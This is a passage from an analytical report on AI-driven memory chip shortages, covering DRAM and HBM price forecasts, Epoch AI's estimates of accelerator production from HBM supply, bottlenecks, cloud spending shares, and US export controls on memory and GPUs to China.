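| Micron | September 2026 | 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026, no end in sight | Demand outgrows every clean room now planned |
| SK hynix | October 2026 | Shortage through 2030 | Demand outgrows supply for four more years |

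At the end of July, TrendForce still expected prices to keep rising through 2027. On November 25 it cut its 2027 forecasts to $1.153 trillion for DRAM revenue, up 69% on 2026, and $419.3 billion for NAND revenue, up 29%, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Two days later it forecast that DRAM prices would fall.

Some Chinese cloud providers had cut their orders outside long-term agreements. North American providers quickly took the server DRAM that this freed, but Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026) reported that US providers were adding fewer solid-state drive orders than the Chinese companies were cutting. The Chinese companies had too few GPUs to put the drives to use, plenty of stock, and less income from AI than they had hoped for, according to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026).

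TrendForce expects makers to raise NAND investment by 26.7% in 2027, to $29.9 billion, and the supply of bits by 25–30%, partly by stacking more layers (권, 2026, *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*). It forecasts that NAND contract prices will be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and that every type of NAND will get cheaper from the second quarter.

Even after the cut, the forecast has DRAM revenue growing in 2027, and more than half of that growth comes from price rises that have already happened. TrendForce's figures imply DRAM revenue of about $682 billion in 2026. The first three quarters brought in $444 billion, which leaves about $238 billion for the fourth. If revenue stayed at that level in every quarter of 2027, the year's total would be $952 billion, 40% more than in 2026.

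すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) lists TrendForce's reasons for caution about 2028. The US midterm elections could slow the building of data centers. Nvidia could change how it finances neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing power. New US export rules could reduce server orders in Asia. TrendForce doesn't predict any of these, but says companies are planning more carefully because of them. Its base case assumes only that server shipments grow more slowly while supply keeps rising.

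TrendForce's record is a reason to doubt its current forecast. In September 2025 it expected DRAM contract prices to peak late that year and decline from early 2026 because new capacity was coming, but prices nearly doubled in the first quarter. The current forecast uses the same reasoning, though this time the new capacity is larger and some buyers have already cut orders.

Cloud providers' budgets support it too. In August TrendForce forecast that their capital spending, after nearly doubling in 2026, would grow another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%. With total spending in 2025 set at 100, memory spending would rise from 93 in 2026 to 202 in 2027, while spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall about 10%, from 105 to 95. That could happen only if providers added computing power more slowly or other equipment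 got cheaper, and either would weaken the case for such high memory prices. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, noted in July that some providers already had negative free cash flow.

Memory makers have more direct knowledge of orders. Micron's chief executive said in September that he could not see supply and demand balancing at any point, even with all the clean rooms the industry plans. In November the head of Micron's Japanese business said customers were getting about half of the DRAM they asked for. That gap mostly reflects inflated orders, since TrendForce put the 2026 DRAM shortfall at only 1–2% and Gartner put it at 6.3%.

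Memory makers also benefit when buyers and investors believe their forecasts of a long shortage. A customer that expects a shortage until 2030 has good reason to sign a five-year contract with a price floor, and investors pay more for shares in a company whose profits they expect to last. Makers' spending on factories is better evidence of what they believe, since Micron is unlikely to spend over $50 billion in a year on factories it expects to leave idle. But much of the money is going into buildings, which makers can leave empty for a while.

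Samsung's Kim Yong-kwan told a Morgan Stanley conference in November that neoclouds were only about 8% of the market, so their financial troubles were unlikely to threaten AI growth as a whole. But losing half of that demand would still cut the total by 4%, about the size of the shortfall. Samsung had made its forecast in July, on the same call where it described its multi-year contracts (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*).

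Companies that hold inventory have a similar interest. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, warned in November that the worst of the shortage would last until mid-2027 and that supply was unlikely to match demand before late 2028. If customers believe this warning, they will buy modules now.

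Research firms sell to both memory makers and buyers, so they have less reason to favor either side, though they gain from frequent revisions, which keep clients reading. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the market to keep growing until 2028 (Chiang, *Sigmaintell*, 2026). Goldman Sachs, whose clients trade memory shares, cut its price targets for Samsung and SK hynix in November. It thinks 2027 may be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years but is cautious about 2028, according to a headline carried by 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

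Nearly everyone expects DRAM to stay scarce through most of 2027. Views differ on 2028, when the new factories start to affect supply, mainly because people disagree about whether AI companies will still be increasing their purchases faster than memory makers can add wafers.

### How the boom could end in a glut

A glut can develop even if AI spending doesn't fall. Suppose the market is in balance, and over the next year makers raise supply by 20% while the amount that buyers want at the old price grows by 12%. Supply then exceeds demand by about 7% at that price. The price drops by 29% if the elasticities of supply and demand add up to 0.2, and by half if they add up to 0.1, even though in both cases buyers take more memory than a year earlier.

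Supply could plausibly grow that much in 2028 and 2029. The Yongin, Idaho, Tongluo and P5 factories should all be adding output by then, and Hiroshima and the second Idaho factory should follow soon after. The Chinese maker CXMT is also expanding. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported in July that a rally in memory shares had stalled because investors were worried about oversupply.

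Buying machines late lets memory makers scale back an expansion, which they couldn't do in the 1990s. If orders weaken in 2027, SK hynix can leave some of Yongin's six clean rooms empty and save about 20 trillion won on each. But any one company gains by filling its rooms while the others wait. The three big makers may limit output, as they did in 2023, but CXMT didn't cut production then and has less reason to now.

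Memory makers would be richer entering this slump than they were entering any earlier one. Micron's gross margin was 87% in its latest quarter, and it would still be 74% if prices halved and costs stayed the same. The new factories will raise costs, because makers have to write off the machines whether or not they use them. Writing off 120 trillion won of equipment at Yongin over five years would cost 24 trillion won a year. That is a large expense for a half-idle plant, but it is less than 25% of what Samsung earned in its last quarter. Shareholders are at greater risk than the companies, because investors have priced the shares as if the profits will last. Smaller makers are also more exposed, because they have no long-term contracts with cloud providers.

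If the new factories led to a surplus, governments would have helped to pay for it. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, lists future overcapacity among the questions that the shortage raises for the United States. The New York project is most at risk because it is due last and Micron could slow it down with the least loss. Grants tied to milestones limit the waste, since a government doesn't pay for a stage the company never builds. A surplus is also less of a failure for a government than for a memory maker if the government's aim was to have factories at home and enough chips in the next shortage.

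Buyers of phones and computers would benefit slowly, and storage should get cheaper first. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that device makers may fit smaller drives at the same price, so some of the saving may never reach customers.

DDR5 DRAM cost $3 per gigabit in September 2026 and would reach about $3.80 by mid-2027 at the midpoint of TrendForce's forecasts. At that price, the chips alone for 16 gigabytes of laptop memory would cost about $490, up from $70 in October 2025. If contract prices fell 10% every quarter from the start of 2028, those chips would still cost about $320 at the end of that year and would not return to $70 until 2032. If prices fell 20% a quarter, the chips would be back at $70 in early 2030.

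## Counting AI computing power through memory, and finding the bottleneck

Nvidia, Google and Amazon don't publish how many AI accelerators they make, and the companies that use them seldom say how many they have. Outsiders can estimate both numbers by tracking HBM. Patel and colleagues note that every leading accelerator for generative AI has HBM, and little of it goes into anything else. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make almost all of it, and analysts follow their sales closely. Each accelerator model has a known amount of HBM, such as 288 gigabytes in Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, so analysts can use HBM sales to work out roughly how many accelerators the memory could supply. DDR5 sales would be much less useful for this, because DDR5 also goes into PCs and ordinary servers.

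### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates how much of the world's HBM, advanced packaging and advanced logic goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest US designers of accelerators. Logic here means the processor dies that do the arithmetic.

Epoch starts with revenue, which companies report for whole divisions. It divides the revenue from accelerators by an estimated average price and splits the result among models. Google mostly keeps its TPUs, so Epoch infers their number from Broadcom's revenue, since Broadcom helps Google make them. Broadcom expected $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue in its second fiscal quarter of 2026, about 40% of it from networking. Epoch assumes Google accounts for 85% of the rest, or about $5.5 billion, and from this estimates 441,000 TPUs for the first three months of the year, with a 90% range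 of 261,000 to 628,000.

Sales figures leave out chips that a company has made but not sold, which also use up components. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of materials, unfinished chips and unsold products. Accountants value such stock at what it cost to make, so Epoch divides the GPU portion by the estimated cost of making one GPU. Epoch checked this method against Nvidia's 2025 write-off of $1.9 billion of H20 chips, a model made for China, after a new US export restriction. At Epoch's estimated cost per chip, the write-off covered 600,000–700,000 H20s, the same range as in other reports.

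Chip makers use components weeks before anyone sells the finished chip. Epoch assumes a gap of about ten weeks for logic and eight for HBM and packaging. It therefore counts two-thirds of the HBM in one quarter's chip sales as used in the previous quarter.

Three formulas convert chips into components:

HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

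logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package also ruins the logic and HBM inside it. At $13 per gigabyte and a 95% yield, for example, a million Blackwell Ultra chips would use about $3.9 billion of HBM, or 11% of the $35 billion Micron estimated for the whole HBM market in 2025.

Epoch also estimates the total supply. For HBM, it divides one maker's quarterly HBM revenue by that maker's market share. For packaging, it uses analysts' reports of how many wafers TSMC can process each month. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometer processes by an estimated price per wafer, then allows for the roughly 10% that other companies make.

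Nearly all of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch gives each one a range and runs the calculation 10,000 times, drawing values at random from the ranges. It reports the median and the interval that contains 90% of the results. The interval reflects only the uncertainty included in the model, so a wrong assumption, such as how much of Nvidia's inventory consists of GPUs, could put the true figure outside it.

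### What the four designers use

Epoch published its first estimates for 2025 early in 2026 and later revised them.

| Share of world supply in 2025 | HBM (by value) | Advanced packaging | Advanced logic wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four designers, first estimate | Over 90% | Over 90% | About 12% |
| Four designers, revised estimate | About 90% | About 87% | About 10% |
| Nvidia alone, revised estimate | 69% | 59% | 7% |

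The revision barely changed the estimated number of logic wafers. In the first version, Epoch AI assumed a 16-week gap between making the logic and selling the chip, so it compared 2025 sales with an earlier and smaller supply of about 3.35 million wafers. The quarterly figures in the revised version add up to about 3.8 million. Both 12% of the smaller number and 10% of the larger come to about 400,000 wafers.

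HBM use is close to the limit of supply. In about 5% of the simulation's runs, the four designers use more HBM than the industry sold, which is impossible. TrendForce estimates similar market shares of 68% for Nvidia, 10% for AMD, 9% for Google and 8% for Amazon, compared with Epoch's 69%, 7%, 8% and 6%. The two firms may share some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their estimates were independent.

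Memory is also the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The range for the later figure is 60–67% if only the cost of memory is uncertain. If the costs of all components are uncertain, the worst-case ranges are 42–62% for early 2024 and 54–73% for late 2025. These overlap, but memory's share could have stayed flat only if Epoch had underestimated it in 2024 and overestimated it in 2025, which is unlikely because it used the same method for both. The four designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

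Epoch also calculates the total memory bandwidth of all accelerators shipped since 2022 by multiplying the number of each model by its bandwidth and adding the results. Nvidia reports the H100 and H200 together, although the H200 has higher bandwidth. Epoch therefore models the switch from one to the other as an S-shaped curve, which it fits to six public clues, such as press reports of when H200 deliveries began.

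In the first half of 2026, Epoch AI put the total memory bandwidth of AI chips at 70 million terabytes per second, equal to about 20 million H100s, and growing 4.1-fold a year. When Epoch varied its assumptions about the different versions of each chip, the total ranged from 68 to 75 million and the annual growth from 4.0-fold to 4.5-fold. Bandwidth per chip rose only about 2.4-fold between the H100 and Blackwell, so most of the growth came from selling more chips.

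Total memory bandwidth is a rough guide to how much text the world's AI chips can generate, because reading memory limits the decode phase. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared a theoretical model with 111 benchmark runs and found that servers achieved only about 30% of their rated bandwidth, a figure that also reflects time spent moving data between chips. It estimated that the 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second from a large open model when each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million per second when each contained 128,000.

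The same analysis estimated that arithmetic capacity grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, more slowly than bandwidth. More recent figures on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page show a similar difference. Over one year, arithmetic capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, while the capacity to run AI agents, an index that also reflects memory and the links between chips, grew by a factor of 4.6.

### From memory stacks to accelerators

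Memory data can also reveal chips that sales figures miss. In the last quarter of 2024, the four US designers accounted for only 64% of the HBM that Epoch estimates the industry sold. Buyers whom Epoch doesn't track bought the remaining $2.65 billion, an unusually large amount.

Much of the unexplained amount probably went to China. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks there in December 2024, between the announcement of US export rules on HBM and the date they took full effect. At 16 gigabytes per stack and $12–15 per gigabyte, those stacks were worth $1.3–1.7 billion, or half to nearly two-thirds of the unexplained amount. In the next quarter the unexplained amount fell to $940 million. Epoch calculated the unexplained amount from the makers' revenue and US chip sales, without using the shipment estimate,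 so the two estimates support each other.

The stacks set a limit on how many accelerators Chinese companies could build with them:

maximum accelerators = stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses 8 memory stacks, so 7 million stacks could supply at most 875,000 chips. Patel and colleagues put China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. The full stockpile would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

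Actual output can differ from 875,000 for several reasons.

| Complication | What it does to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Packaging failures | At an 80% yield, 7 million stacks make 700,000 accelerators |
| Different stack counts | Huawei's older 910B has 4 stacks, so the limit would be 1.75 million |
| Other buyers and uses | If Huawei gets 80% of the stacks, it can build at most 700,000 910Cs |
| Hoarding | The limit applies to all years together, not to any one year |
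| Smuggling | Later deliveries add to the stockpile |
| Chips without HBM | The count misses them entirely |

The estimated yield is uncertain. According to TrendForce, industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910C processors survive packaging. The sources also said Huawei believed it had stored enough HBM for a year of production, which is why HBM stacks from 2024 still matter in 2026.

In a study of Huawei, Epoch AI estimated how many accelerators the whole stockpile could produce. Thirteen million stacks of 16 gigabytes hold 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch assumes Huawei received 80% of them, or 166 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had built about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. Those chips hold 97 million gigabytes, and at a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have used 122 million to make them. At the same yield, the remaining 45 million would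 supply another 280,000 910Cs in 2026. The stockpile would produce about 1.2 million Huawei accelerators in all, a quarter fewer than the simple division allows for the full 13 million stacks.

Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch looks at the monthly revenue of two distributors that allegedly smuggled Samsung's HBM, treats any unusual increase as HBM sold to China, and divides the increase by a price of $15 per gigabyte. This gives enough memory for about 150,000 accelerators in 2025 and 80,000 in 2026. Epoch calls the estimate highly speculative, and a distributor's revenue can jump for many other reasons, especially when memory prices are rising fast.

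Chips without HBM have turned out to be the largest gap in counting computing power through HBM. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would be unable to make even a million accelerators in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch now expects it to make about 1.5 million, in line with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. Half of them are a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses memory similar to LPDDR. The other 750,000 use HBM from the stockpile, smugglers or Chinese makers. The prediction therefore held for accelerators with HBM, but Huawei got around the shortage by designing one that doesn't need it. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei intends it for prefill, where bandwidth matters less.

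The number of accelerators is also a poor measure of computing power. Epoch's estimates imply that the average Huawei chip in 2026 equals 0.6 of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip equals 3.9. Counting HBM works best for finding large amounts of computing power missing from other records, and for checking whether a claimed number of chips is possible. Governments trying to verify limits on AI computing power would face the same gaps.

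Customs records provide another check that doesn't depend on HBM. Epoch's data on chip imports suggest that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Smuggled chips can be missing from customs records too, but a smuggler would have to hide both the memory and the finished accelerators to avoid both counts.

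### What limited AI growth, and when

Companies can build only as many AI servers as the scarcest part allows. Buyers use nearly all of that part and bid up its price, while other parts pile up. Of these signs of a bottleneck, the near-total use of the scarce part is clearest in Epoch's estimates.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of advanced packaging | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
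| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then raised its capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later. By mid-2025, customers were stockpiling one of its older kinds of packaging, although the kind Blackwell needed remained scarce.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) argues that HBM became the bottleneck in 2025. By the end of the year, the four designers used 97% of it, and SK hynix and Micron had sold all they could make. But HBM has few uses outside AI accelerators, so the designers would buy most of it even in a glut. Nvidia was also adding to its HBM inventory, and Epoch counts most of these purchases in the fourth quarter, which raises that share.

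The HBM bottleneck seems to have come later than Epoch says, since until December 2025 TrendForce still expected HBM prices to fall in 2026. HBM was probably in short supply for most of 2025 but became the clearest limit on accelerator production around the end of the year. The evidence for an HBM bottleneck in 2026 is much stronger. Epoch cites reports that big customers offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and even for the lithography machines in them.

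Server CPUs became a bottleneck in the second quarter of 2026, when US cloud providers had more DRAM than they could install. This was probably temporary, since TrendForce expected CPU supply to improve gradually from the second half of 2026 through 2027. It also forecast that the supply of server memory modules would grow only 15–20% in 2027, much more slowly than server CPU shipments. If both forecasts are right, ordinary server memory will again limit the number of servers.

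Advanced logic has been less of a constraint because AI chip designers used only about a tenth of the supply. When they need more, they can outbid the companies that make phone and PC chips for existing capacity, without waiting for a new factory. Epoch's estimates imply that the four designers used about 180,000 logic wafers in 2024 and 380,000 in 2025. Their use grew by a factor of 2.2, while total supply grew by a factor of 1.5. At those rates, their share of supply would reach about 14% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 28% in 2028.

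The pressure on the newest processes will be greater than these averages suggest. Nvidia's Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometer process, while Blackwell used an older one. Only about 1.4 million of the 3.8 million advanced wafers in 2025 were 3-nanometer. If AI designers had made all of their 2025 chips on 3-nanometer wafers, they would have needed about 27% of the supply. Apple probably uses more of these wafers than all four AI designers combined, so Nvidia's chips would compete directly with the iPhone's for supply. Epoch expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

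Epoch's component data leave out electricity and buildings, so they can't show directly whether power limits AI. If it did, finished accelerators would probably pile up because there was nowhere to plug them in. Nvidia had $8.8 billion of finished products in January 2026, measured at cost. Reuters reported that these included about 700,000 H200s, probably meant for China, which would account for about $2.4 billion. The remaining $6.4 billion was less than half of what Nvidia spent on accelerator components in the previous quarter. That doesn't suggest a glut, but Nvidia's inventory doesn't include accelerators that cloud providers have bought and not yet installed.

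### Memory's share of cloud providers' spending

In August, TrendForce put memory's share of the largest cloud providers' capital spending at 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Around July, the consulting firm Deloitte gave much lower estimates of memory's share of their data center investment, roughly 30% in 2026 and 36% in 2027. For every dollar spent on other things in 2026, TrendForce's estimate implies 89 cents spent on memory, and Deloitte's implies about 43 cents. For 2027, the amounts are $2.13 and about 56 cents.

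Part of the gap comes from timing, because Deloitte took its shares from an April SemiAnalysis post, published before much of the year's price increase. TrendForce's calculation assumes that server DRAM contract prices rise about 270% over 2026 and server drive prices rise 235%. It also allows for HBM prices to rise another 70–140% in 2027.

Timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. At the end of May, TrendForce forecast DRAM revenue of $619 billion for 2026 and $903 billion for 2027. Its November forecasts imply about $682 billion and $1,153 billion, increases of 10% and 28%. Increases of that size can't account for a doubling of memory spending in 2026 or a near quadrupling in 2027, unless SemiAnalysis's April forecast was much more cautious than TrendForce's in May.

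The two firms may also be counting different things. TrendForce measures memory as a share of providers' total capital spending, and Deloitte as a share of their data center investment. Deloitte's smaller base should make its percentage higher, so this difference makes the gap harder to explain. Neither firm says how it values the HBM inside an Nvidia server. A cloud provider pays Nvidia's price for that memory, which may be several times what the memory maker received.

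Worldwide memory sales provide a check on both estimates. Deloitte expects the largest cloud providers to spend more than $1 trillion in 2026, so TrendForce's 47% share would be about $470 billion and Deloitte's 30% share about $300 billion. TrendForce estimates that HBM and server modules account for 51% of DRAM bits in 2026, worth about $350 billion at average prices. Assuming servers also take half of the $325 billion in NAND sales that TrendForce's figures imply, all server buyers worldwide would spend about $510 billion on memory. The largest cloud providers would have to buy 92% of that memory to reach TrendForce's figure, but only 59% to reach Deloitte's.

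TrendForce's estimate of 68% for 2027 is harder to believe. If spending grew 50% to $1.5 trillion, 68% of that would be $1.02 trillion. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast only $1.08 trillion in revenue from all memory sold in 2027, including the chips in phones and PCs. The estimate is more plausible against TrendForce's larger forecast of about $1.57 trillion, but $1.02 trillion would still be 65% of the market. TrendForce also made the estimate before it cut its 2027 revenue forecasts in November.

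Cloud providers know what they pay for memory, and the little they have disclosed points towards the lower estimate. In spring 2026, Microsoft's $190 billion capital spending outlook included about $25 billion for higher component prices, and Meta raised its spending plan by $10 billion for the same reason, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026). That $25 billion is 13% of Microsoft's budget. Assuming only memory became more expensive, it would make up about 20% of the budget if its price had tripled and about 26% if its price had doubled. Memory prices have risen a lot since then, so memory's share for the whole of 2026 is probably between 30% and 47%.

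Memory's share of the cost is lower in data centers that run only AI. Deloitte puts memory at about a quarter of the cost of parts in a high-end AI rack, and servers at about 60% of the $38 billion cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center, which implies that memory is about 15% of the total. Either cloud providers are also spending heavily on memory for ordinary servers and storage, or the rack figure is already out of date.

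### What higher memory prices do to a dollar of computing

When memory gets more expensive, a fixed budget buys fewer servers. If memory makes up a share *s* of spending at the new prices, and costs *m* times as much as before, then:

equipment per dollar, compared with before = (1 − s) + s ÷ m

Suppose that memory cost cloud providers three times as much per bit in 2026 as in 2025. (The price of server DRAM rose more than that, but the price of HBM rose much less.) If memory is 30% of their spending, a dollar buys 20% less equipment than at 2025 prices, and if it is 47%, a dollar buys 31% less. Cloud providers' spending is nearly doubling in 2026, but by this calculation they would get only 36–58% more equipment.

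A dollar still buys more computing power than it did a year ago, because newer accelerators do more work. Epoch estimates that the computing power of the accelerators sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If cloud providers' spending doubled while the computing power they bought grew 2.5-fold, each dollar would buy about 25% more. At 2025 memory prices, it would have bought about 55–80% more. The comparison is rough because the two growth rates cover different buyers and periods, but the memory shortage seems to have slowed the fall in the cost of computing without reversing it.

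HBM will have a larger effect in 2027, because its price has lagged behind DDR5. At TrendForce's average HBM prices, the 288 gigabytes on one accelerator cost about $3,800 in 2026 and would cost about $8,500 in 2027. Epoch puts the price of a Blackwell Ultra at roughly $40,000. If Nvidia passed on only the extra $4,700, the price would rise 12%. If it kept an assumed gross margin of 75%, it would charge four times the extra cost, and the price would rise 47%. TrendForce expects more expensive memory to give Nvidia and others a justification for charging more.

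Cloud providers can spend more or buy systems with less memory. TrendForce lists smaller server modules, less HBM on future AI chips, and processors with a single model built permanently into the silicon. These changes make computation cheaper but leave less memory for long conversations.

Cutting the memory on each chip also changes how much computing power analysts should infer from HBM sales. Epoch assumes that Rubin Ultra will do slightly more arithmetic than Rubin with 256 gigabytes of HBM instead of 288, so each gigabyte would support about 22% more arithmetic. If Nvidia cut the memory to 192 gigabytes, the lowest figure in recent reports, each gigabyte would support about 63% more. An analyst who still used Rubin's ratio of arithmetic to memory would then underestimate the new chips' arithmetic capacity by more than a third.

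## Export controls on memory and China's own producers

The United States has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024, so Huawei has had to build accelerators with stockpiled foreign HBM. The US government has also limited the memory bandwidth of accelerators sold to China and restricted which machines Chinese memory factories may import. China's government restricts imports too, and in late 2026 it was rejecting accelerators that the United States had approved for sale.

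### The rule on HBM

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the HBM controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). It argued that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, so cutting off the memory would slow China's efforts to make its own advanced AI chips.

The rule covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter:

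memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack

An Nvidia H200's six HBM stacks provide 4.8 terabytes per second, or 800 gigabytes per second each. If a stack covers roughly 100 square millimeters, its bandwidth density is about 8 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, four times the limit. An ordinary DDR5 chip has a density of about 0.1. The bureau noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. It chose density because designers could get around a limit on bandwidth alone by using a larger number of smaller stacks.

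Most HBM comes from South Korea, outside the normal reach of American law. But the United States claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology, software or machines, under its foreign direct product rules. Almost every chip factory uses such machines, so Samsung needs a US license to ship HBM from South Korea to China, or to a Chinese company's operations in another country. The bureau refuses these applications by default, but it approves them by default when the buyer in China belongs to a company based in a country that is not under a US arms embargo.

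The control is easier to enforce because so few companies make HBM. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all sellers. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. HBM scores 4,174, equivalent to a market with 2.4 equal sellers. Akimitsu argues that the danger of depending on such a market is losing supply, because a higher input price barely changes the cost of the final product. That price effect is small for many materials but large for HBM, since memory made up 63% of the component cost of leading accelerators at the end of 2025.

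The rule has an exception for slower HBM, with a density below 3.3. Companies can send it to a packaging site in China if a US or allied company runs the site and the designer of the finished chip bought the memory directly from the seller. The packager must also confirm in writing that it sent the chips to that designer. The bureau wanted to keep distributors out of these sales because they could divert the memory to other buyers.

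Once a manufacturer joins HBM to a processor, the export rules on processors apply instead of those on HBM. In principle, a Chinese buyer could therefore import a weak processor with HBM attached and remove the memory.

The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, but companies had until December 31 to comply with the HBM controls. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China that month, according to Epoch AI. Under Epoch's assumptions about Huawei's share and packaging losses, that was enough for about 560,000 Ascend 910C accelerators. Huawei had built about 610,000 by the end of 2025, so the four-week delay may have given it enough memory for nearly a year of production.

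### Calculations per second and memory bandwidth

Before 2025, US limits on AI chips mainly restricted calculation speed. The main measure, total processing performance, multiplies the trillions of operations a chip does each second by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under those limits. By Nvidia's specifications, the H20 does about 15% as many 16-bit calculations per second as the H100, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes, compared with 80) and reads it faster (4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.4).

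The table compares how fast two H100s and two H20s could run Llama 3 70B, whose weights take 140 gigabytes. The speeds are upper limits, calculated with the decoding formulas for conversations of 8,192 tokens.

| | Two H100s | Two H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left for conversations | 20 GB | 52 GB |
| Conversations that fit | 7 | 19 |
| Total output, tokens per second | 300 | 800 |
| Time to process a 100,000-token prompt | 7 seconds | 47 seconds |

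The H20 does so few calculations per second that it is slow at reading a long prompt and would be slow at training a model, but its faster memory makes it better than the H100 at generating text. Verdict, citing Bloomberg, drew the same distinction between training models and running them. A limit on calculations per second therefore blocks the H100 but allows the H20, while a limit on memory bandwidth blocks both.

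Memory bandwidth also matters for training. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the US think tank IAPS, explains that higher bandwidth lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently. Higher bandwidth also helps with mixture-of-experts designs.

Neither kind of limit restricts how many chips a customer can buy, so buyers can largely make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Four H200s have the same total memory bandwidth as one Rubin and nearly twice as much memory, though they use more electricity and the links between them can become the new bottleneck.

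### Sales of the H20 and H200

On April 9, 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The government was worried that China would use H20s in a supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that in late July the government signaled it might allow the sales as part of a trade truce with China.

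The next change let China apply for a much better chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, allows case-by-case review of applications for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies with a bandwidth of 4,800, but Blackwell's 8,000 is over the limit.

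The seller has to show that US customers won't wait longer for their orders and that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as US customers have. It must also certify that the exports won't take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Foundries make the processor dies, but HBM was the scarcer part by then. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM3E, so two use about as much memory as one Blackwell Ultra.

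The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States to qualify. There, an independent laboratory tests a sample and the government charges a 25% tariff. The January rule hardly helps the H20, because it limits exports to China to half of a chip's US sales. Nvidia made the H20 for China, so that limit would be close to zero.

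IAPS objected that exports of up to half the number of chips sold in the United States would still greatly improve China's capabilities. China's government has so far kept sales well below that level. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. US licenses reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

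Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000–30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

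The United States has also moved to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on chip sales by renting computing power abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply chips to any data center in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. About 190 Rubin GPUs, fewer than three racks, would reach it. Total processing performance does not include memory bandwidth, so a data center with slower processors and fast memory could generate more text for Chinese customers before it needed a license.

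### Equipment for memory factories

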